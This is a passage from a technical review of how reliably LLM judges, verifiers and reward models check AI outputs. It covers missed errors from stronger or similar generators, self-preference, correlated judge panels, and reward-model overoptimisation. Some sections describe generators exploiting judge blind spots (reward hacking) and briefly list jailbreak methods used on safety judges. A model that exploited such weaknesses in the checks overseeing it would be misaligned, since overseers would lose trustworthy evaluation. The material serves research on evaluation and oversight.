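The accuracies so far are for questions that the judges had not seen in training. Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on their training questions, using new responses from the same generators as in training. On DeepScaleR, the judges were on average 4.9 points more accurate on the familiar questions. The Mistral-24B judge trained on strong responses with SFT and DPO had the largest gap, scoring 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on new ones. The untrained base models did about equally well on both sets, so the new questions were not much harder in themselves. On MMLU-Pro, the gaps were between 1.1 and 4.5 points.

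A change of questions can therefore reduce a fine-tuned judge's accuracy as much as a change of generator, and in practice the two often happen together. On DeepScaleR, weak-trained judges were on average 8.1 points less accurate on strong responses to new questions than on weak responses to familiar ones. The Mistral-24B judge trained with both methods dropped the most, from 76.9% to 65.2%. Someone who had validated that judge on fresh answers to its training questions would have expected it to be wrong on 23% of pairs, but it was wrong on 35% after both changes.

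### Verifiers and the errors of stronger generators

Zhou and colleagues found much larger effects for verifiers, which judge a single response, whereas a pairwise judge always has a correct response to compare with the incorrect one. They used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both generators and verifiers, giving 225 combinations. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on general knowledge and 901 requiring reasoning in ordinary language. None of the verifiers had been trained specifically to judge.

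Strong and weak generators fail on different problems, which could distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated true positive rates only on problems that every generator solved at least once, and true negative rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. For each rate, they drew one correct or incorrect response per problem from each generator, so that every problem counted equally, and averaged the results over eight draws.

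The true positive rate was above 0.7 for most combinations and rose slightly as generators got stronger, approaching 1.0 for the best, while the true negative rate fell. Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate dropped from 0.68 on mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 on those by Qwen3-32B, which means it accepted 32% of the weaker model's wrong solutions and 83% of the stronger model's. Even if its true positive rate had risen from 0.7 to 1.0, its balanced accuracy would have dropped from 69% to 58.5%.

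This drop comes from one pair of generators and is probably steeper than most. The verifier and the stronger generator are also both from Alibaba's Qwen series, which may have contributed. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models and found that verification helps less as the verifier and the generator become more similar. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the true negative rate fell for nearly all 15 verifiers, including those from other developers, and in all three subject areas.

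Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to strong generators making fewer surface errors. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. The verifier rejected the solution. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to count surface errors, which included such contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers.

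GPT-4o rejected more errors than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage narrowed as generators got stronger, because both verifiers missed more errors. Filtering a strong generator's answers with either verifier raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points. The true negative rate also fell for two Qwen3 verifiers that reason at length before answering, for the larger Qwen3-235B, and under two alternative prompts. It fell less steeply for the reasoning verifiers, so longer reasoning may help somewhat.

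These results are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues, although the drops look far worse. Suppose a judge gives every polished solution a higher score, whether or not it is correct. A verifier with a fixed threshold will then accept more correct solutions from a strong generator and also more wrong ones, the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. In a pairwise comparison, both responses come from the strong generator and both get the higher score, so the choice between them may not change. Singh and colleagues also average over groups of generators, while the example of 0.68 and 0.17 compares two individual models. A small drop in pairwise accuracy should therefore not reassure a developer who uses a judge to accept or reject single answers.

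### Safety judges

Stronger generators may not be harder for safety judges to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges, including LlamaGuard-3, with human labels. The outputs came from Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B. Researchers had tried to get harmful content from these models with 100 harmful requests and five attack methods. The simplest method was to make the request unchanged. Others added a machine-optimised string of characters, had a second model keep rewriting the request, or tried up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions of it.

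People then labelled 6,642 outputs on a five-point scale. An output counted as harmful if the model had at least partly complied with the request, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. For the main comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 2,746 of these outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time.

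Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. Averaged over judges and attacks, the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge than the larger models'. Accuracy also depended on the attack, whose effect differed between models. On replies to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Moving the threshold between "safe" and "harmful" would not have helped much. When the judge JailJudge had to pick the harmful output from a random pair of Llama-3.1-8B outputs, one harmful and one harmless, it succeeded between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

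The selection of outputs explains part of this poor performance. People labelled only outputs that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and 78% of those turned out to be harmless. StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged most of the sample. Safety judges tend to make the same mistakes, so they would probably do better on a random sample, which would include many plain refusals. The selection could also affect the comparison between models, if StrongREJECT's false alarms on small models' outputs are more confusing than those on large models' outputs.

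Safety judging might still plausibly differ from checking mathematics, because a model's incompetence makes its mathematical errors easier to see but can make its responses to harmful requests harder to classify. A small model may mix compliance with nonsense, where a large one either refuses clearly or complies clearly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test this explanation. The evidence from reasoning tasks is also much stronger, since it covers 15 generators, compared with four for safety, and most of its ground truth comes from answer keys. It is therefore reasonable to expect stronger generators' mistakes to be harder to spot in reasoning tasks, but there is no good basis for expecting the same of harmful content.

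### Tests with newer models

The generators in these three studies are well behind the best models of late 2026. Several tests from 2026 involve newer models, but none repeats Singh and colleagues' full design.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a benchmark in which judges compare a correct answer with a flawed one, comes closest to a controlled change of generator. For 200 items, it replaced GPT-4o's flawed answers with new ones by Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping the questions, the correct answers and the types of error the same. The judges' accuracies changed, but their ranking stayed largely the same for most types of error. For answers that left out something important, the old and new rankings were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.25), though that figure is uncertain because each type of error had only 50 items and the judges' scores were close together. A developer who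 changes generators may be able to keep the same judge, but will need to measure its error rate again.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained judges on responses from weaker models, stronger models, or the generator that the judge would later help train. Each judge improved on the kind of responses it was trained on, but only the judge trained on the generator's own responses led to a better generator. Improving the generator is a stricter test than Singh and colleagues' BackCompatibility, by which judges trained on strong models' responses did well on weak models' responses. Apparently, a judge can be accurate enough to compare another model's responses in a test but not accurate enough to train that model.

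By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows that a judge can stay calibrated on a model it has never seen. The paper adjusted a judge so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers by four older models were correct, then left the judge unchanged. When the judge later scored answers by Qwen3-1.7B, which was itself changing during training, its probabilities still tracked the true accuracy well and erred slightly on the cautious side. But Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, so the result does not show that a judge would stay calibrated on a much stronger one.

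Other tests varied the judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that frontier models had only slightly higher balanced accuracy than much smaller open models. But the smaller models accepted substantially more flawed proofs, so they would be riskier judges of a generator whose mistakes are hard to see.

Newer judges can also err mainly in the opposite direction, by rejecting valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall, but every model's programs were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work, with true positive rates of 21% to 70% and true negative rates of 79% to 96%. The main risk with checkers like these may be that they reject a new generator's valid solutions because the checker's author did not anticipate them.

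The largest differences between generators come from a related task, telling AI-made images from real ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well four multimodal models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, could find AI-made images among pictures of the kind people submit as legal evidence. On average, they detected more than half of the images made by Qwen-Image-Plus and Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but 14.8% of those made by GPT-Image-1.5 and 5.9% of those made by Gemini 3 Pro Image. Each detector's results varied about twice as much between generators as between kinds of picture, such as receipts or damaged clothing.

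## Do judges miss the errors of models that resemble them?

How many of a generator's errors a judge catches depends on the generator's strength and probably also on how closely it resembles the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B, which is a strong model but also belongs to the same series. Models trained on similar data with similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, and a judge may well accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judge's error rate could therefore rise when a developer switches to a generator that is equally strong but more like the judge.

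Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between accurate models, even those from different companies.

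Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, which is a very simple form of judging. The resulting error in a generator's measured accuracy is

$$\text{judged} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{generator right, judge wrong}).$$

The first term counts errors that the judge accepts because it shares them, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects because its own answer is wrong. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Most LLM judges read a response before deciding, so their own mistakes don't automatically carry over into their verdicts.

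### Similarity and judge scores

How often two models agree is a poor measure of their similarity, because accurate models will often agree by both being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement).

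CAPA uses multiple-choice questions. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The observed agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the question set $Q$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $m$ options, it is

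$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

CAPA is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$. If the models agree on 70% of questions, CAPA is $0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. CAPA matters for judging because it is lower when two models are wrong in different ways than when they choose the same wrong option.

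Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 generators to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Each generator answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each generator's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

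Judges gave higher scores to generators that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate generators resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. With the generators' accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't show directly that judges miss more errors by similar models, because a judge could also give a higher score by rejecting fewer correct answers. It also doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody has yet made a generator less similar to a judge while keeping everything else about it the same.

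Choosing a judge from another company may help less than it used to. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. The mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

### Wrong answers from six generators

Researchers can test whether a verifier is especially likely to miss its own errors by giving it only wrong answers, some its own and some from other models, so that every acceptance is an error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, producing 20,394 wrong answers. Each model then judged all of these answers without being told which model had written them, giving 122,364 verdicts.

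Comparing raw acceptance rates would be misleading, because some verifiers accept almost anything and some generators' errors are harder to spot. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model that estimates several influences on a yes-or-no outcome at once. For verifier $j$ judging an answer by generator $i$ to question $q$, it can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = v_j + g_i + d + s_j\,\mathbf{1}[i = j] + u_q + u_x + u_{qj}.$$

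Here $v_j$ is the verifier's general leniency, $g_i$ is how easily generator $i$'s errors pass, and $d$ is the dataset's effect. The three $u$ terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a common distribution instead of estimating each one freely. They allow for differences between questions, between individual inputs, and between verifiers on the same question. The term of interest, $s_j$, applies only when the verifier judges its own answer. The odds ratio $e^{s_j}$ is the factor that multiplies the odds of acceptance when the wrong answer is the verifier's own.

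| Verifier | Odds ratio for accepting its own errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

If a verifier had a 50% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean a 70% chance of accepting a comparable wrong answer of its own, and 8.53 would mean about 90%. All six verifiers showed the effect. This is good evidence that the pairing of judge and generator matters beyond the strength of either, at least for small models and medical images. But the experiment compares a model's own errors with other models' errors, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would apply to a sibling or successor of the same model.

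### Frontier models checking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of this kind with larger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them requiring proofs. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and found 780 wrong. The same three models then acted as verifiers. Because the models date from 2025, their individual scores matter less than the overall pattern.

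| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |

The results for each generator only partly fit the idea that judges miss errors like their own. As predicted, Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, not its own, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to find. All three verifiers, including Claude, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Claude was the weakest of the three generators, and weaker generators' errors are generally easier to detect, so the generator's strength seems to have mattered more here than its resemblance to the judge.

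Gemini also accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. A judge that resembles the model it judges can therefore reject less valid work but miss more errors.

Pandit and colleagues used only three generators and made no adjustment like the one in the medical study, so they cannot separate how hard a generator's work is to check in general from how similar the generator is to a particular verifier. The steps are also not independent, because the annotators counted every step that relied on an earlier error as wrong. A verifier that missed one early mistake could easily misjudge the later steps that relied on it.

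### Favouring an answer and failing to see its error

A judge could accept its own wrong answers because it cannot detect the error, or because it favors a familiar style or way of arguing whether or not the answer is right. Rewriting answers in a neutral style might fix the second problem but would not fix the first.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the models had a general preference for their own outputs by having all six judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Such a preference should have applied equally to correct and wrong answers. On average, the models' extra acceptance of their own answers was 7.1 percentage points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones, but this difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its own correct answers about as much as its wrong ones, so a general preference could explain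 much of its result.

A second test gives clearer evidence of shared errors. The models solved questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, so a preference for their own style cannot explain the result: 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. Asking a judge to solve the problem first and then compare answers is therefore a weak safeguard when the same model wrote the answer being judged.

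Studies of self-preference usually have the judge choose between its own answer and another model's. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified because the stronger models' answers were better. But on a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time when it was wrong and the other model was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced such mistakes.

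That 86% combines favouritism with inability, since a model that fails to solve a problem will often fail to recognise the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Judges chose these substitutes nearly as often as their own answers. Across repeats of four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some models still showed a clear bias. On one set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 43.5%, of which 22.9 percentage points remained after the correction.

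This is strong evidence that favouritism doesn't explain most self-preference, but it is not evidence that judges catch their own errors, since a judge that picks wrong answers no matter who wrote them is still unreliable. The substitute answers may also have contained the same mistakes as the answers they replaced. If so, the correction would remove the effect of shared errors along with the effect of difficulty. The objection about hard questions applies less to the medical study, because its regression includes a term for how each verifier does on each question.

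LLM judges can favour their own answers even when the author's name is hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the names reduced the difference by only about 8%. They favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

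The studies therefore measure different things:

| Study | The judge's task | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Mark an answer right or wrong | Overall acceptance, adjusted for the generator's accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | Accept or reject an answer known to be wrong | Missed errors, adjusted for verifier and generator |
| Pandit and colleagues | Mark each step of a solution | Missed errors and wrongful rejections, unadjusted |
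| Chen and colleagues | Choose between its own answer and another | Preference and missed errors together |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Choose between an inferior answer and a better one | Preference for its own answer beyond that for an equally poor one |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Rank several answers | Preference compared with other judges, without an answer key |

### Stacking judges

A developer who distrusts a single verdict can run several checks and keep only the answers that pass them all. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same errors. Han (2026) models such a cascade of checks mathematically in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*.

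Suppose first that the checks never reject a correct answer. Let $p_0$ be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that one check accepts a particular wrong answer. If $\alpha$ were the same for every wrong answer and the checks were independent, a share $\alpha^k$ of wrong answers would survive $k$ checks, and this shrinks very quickly. Han instead lets $\alpha$ vary from one wrong answer to the next. The surviving share is then the average of $\alpha^k$ over the generator's wrong answers, and the probability that an answer is correct once it has passed all $k$ checks is

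$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1 - p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}.$$

When $\alpha$ varies, $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ is larger than $(\mathbb{E}[\alpha])^k$ for two or more checks, so the calculation that assumes independent checks is too optimistic. The first check mainly removes the errors that are easy to catch, which leaves a harder set for the second, and each later check adds less.

If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers independently of the others, 150 wrong answers survive one check, 45 survive two and about 1 survives five. But the 30% could be an average over two kinds of error, with one fifth of the wrong answers in a blind spot where they always pass and the rest passing each check 12.5% of the time. One check would still let 150 wrong answers through (100 from the blind spot and 50 others). Two checks would let about 106 through, and five would let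 through the 100 in the blind spot, which further checks would not remove.

The table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The middle column comes from Han, who uses the same starting figures but gives $\alpha$ a continuous distribution between 0 and 1. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3 in Han's version and 0.58 in the invented blind-spot example.

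| Checks | Independent errors | Smooth variation | One fifth always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 16.7% |

If a share $w$ of wrong answers always passes, the probability that an accepted answer is correct can never exceed

$$r_\infty = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1 - p_0)\,w}.$$

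With $p_0 = 0.5$ and $w = 0.2$, the ceiling is 83.3%.

Real checks also reject some correct answers, so adding checks can make the accepted answers less reliable. In one of Han's examples, the average check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, but falls to 62.3% after twenty. Few correct answers pass nearly every check, so few remain by then, while the wrong answers that remain are ones that nearly always pass.

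Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so the size of these effects in real systems is unknown. A developer could estimate the correlation by collecting a sample of the generator's wrong answers and running a judge twice on each. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In a simulation with five verdicts per answer, errors that always passed looked almost the same as errors that passed 97% of the time, and it took about 50 verdicts to tell them apart. Since $\alpha$ describes how a judge treats a particular generator's errors, the developer would also have to measure it again after changing the generator.

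In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over 4 to 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, and accuracy barely changed. Letting the same model reason for longer helped much more, raising the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates from 59.7 to 70.9. They tested voting, not a cascade, but a vote can't correct an error that the judge makes nearly every time.

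Different judges are not fully independent either. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, a standard approximation gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people on sentences chosen partly for being ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

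The errors of newer models overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

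Adding small open-weight models to a panel of frontier judges brought in more independent evidence, because the two groups shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. But the small models also made more errors, and the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

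Changing what the judge looks at may work better than adding judges. In Jin and colleagues' method, a model that has accepted an answer solves the question again, then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. The model answers that question without seeing either answer, and keeps its original verdict only if what it sees in the image supports it. The method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. Balanced accuracy rose by only 3.5 percentage points, to 61.2%, because the method also rejected more correct answers.

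## What happens when the generator is trained against the judge?

In most of the comparisons so far, a developer built the new generator for other reasons, and the errors that got past the judge were a side effect. When a developer instead trains a generator on the judge's scores, those scores determine how the generator changes. Reinforcement learning makes responses that score above the generator's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A response that the judge overrates therefore becomes more likely at the expense of responses that are just as good or better.

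The judge from the earlier worked example accepts 95% of correct answers, 60% of subtly wrong ones and 4% of obviously wrong ones. Suppose it also accepts every answer that uses a certain trick, although all such answers are wrong. Generator A uses the trick in one answer per thousand. In each round of training, the developer discards the answers that the judge rejects, then trains A until its new answers have the same mix of types as the accepted ones.

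| Rounds | Correct answers | Answers using the trick | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 52.4% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 95.0% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 95.1% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 96.3% | 29.0% |
| 150 | 18.6% | 81.4% | 99.1% | 82.4% |

For the first ten rounds, training works very well. But the judge accepts the trick slightly more often than correct answers, and this advantage compounds until most answers use the trick. The acceptance rate never falls, so a developer who watched only that figure would see steady progress. This is overoptimisation, in which the judge's scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. A test on a thousand of A's original answers would have contained about one example of the fault.

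### How a reward model trains a generator

The usual procedure, as Ackermann and colleagues describe it, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes a language model on example responses, which gives the starting generator, $G_1$. A reward model $r_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, then learns from people's comparisons of $G_1$'s responses. It gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

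$$\ell(x, y_w, y_l; \theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If a reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, it assigns that preference a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator $G$ to maximise the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from $G_1$:

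$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim G}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(G \,\Vert\, G_1), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(G \,\Vert\, G_1) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim G}\left[\log \frac{G(y \mid x)}{G_1(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the generator writes more responses that $G_1$ would rarely have written. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the term penalizes this drift. The penalty is meant to keep the generator's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

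The generator that maximises this objective exactly has a simple form:

$$G^*(y \mid x) \propto G_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reward model overrates a response by $e$ points, the error multiplies that response's weight in the optimal policy by $\exp(e/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Ackermann and colleagues use, overrating one of two equally good responses by 0.1 points multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 7.4. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops short of it. The KL penalty limits how far the generator drifts, whether towards better responses or merely overrated ones.

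### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

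They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the generator writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(G \Vert G_1)}$ as the measure of drift, and the starting generator's gold score set to zero, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d).$$

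The coefficients depend on the proxy. In both cases, the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-$n$, it peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the generator had drifted. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

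The larger generator did not exploit the proxy more. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores after almost the same amount of drift, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, given that verifiers miss more errors from strong generators, but both generators were small by current standards.

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from selecting high scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true score. Under this model, the average true score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. The fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have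 another cause, such as a proxy that becomes systematically wrong on responses unlike its training data.

Overoptimization also occurs when a generator is trained without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train the generator directly on comparisons instead of using a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

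*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the number of comparisons to the formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ is large enough, more drift brings no further gain unless the reward model gets more data. Because of the logarithm, the data requirement grows very fast: doubling the useful amount of drift means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

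Some kinds of reward model may be easier to exploit than others. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that models that score individual steps are often better at picking the best of several solutions. That advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where generators may exploit such models severely because step-level scores are noisier.

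### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the limited-capacity problem described earlier, in which the reward model that best fits $G_1$'s responses is no longer the best one for the current generator $G_i$. Asking people to compare $G_i$'s responses would address this directly, but it is slow and expensive. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to pairs that the current generator is likely to write.

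The weight comes from the density ratio, which for a pair is the product of the ratios for its two responses:

$$w_i(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{G_i(y_w \mid x)\; G_i(y_l \mid x)}{G_1(y_w \mid x)\; G_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If $G_i$ is three times as likely as $G_1$ to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair has a weight of 1.5. The probability of the prompt cancels out of the ratio, and so does the probability that people prefer $y_w$, because neither depends on which generator wrote the pair. Averaging the weighted loss over pairs from $G_1$ then gives the ordinary loss on pairs from $G_i$:

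$$L_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{G_1}\big[w_i(x, y_w, y_l)\,\ell(x, y_w, y_l; \theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{G_i}\big[\ell(x, y_w, y_l; \theta)\big].$$

In theory, the developer should retrain the reward model after every update to the generator, which would take far too much computing. OCRM works in stages:

1. Train the reward model on the original comparisons, and train the generator on its scores for 100,000 samples.
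2. Calculate the weight of each original pair under the current generator, and retrain the reward model with those weights.
3. Continue training the generator with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures drift from the generator at the start of this stage instead of from $G_1$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for as many stages as planned.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for the fully weighted loss. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the reward model obtained from $N$ weighted comparisons, and $\theta^*$ the best one in the model class for $G_i$. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

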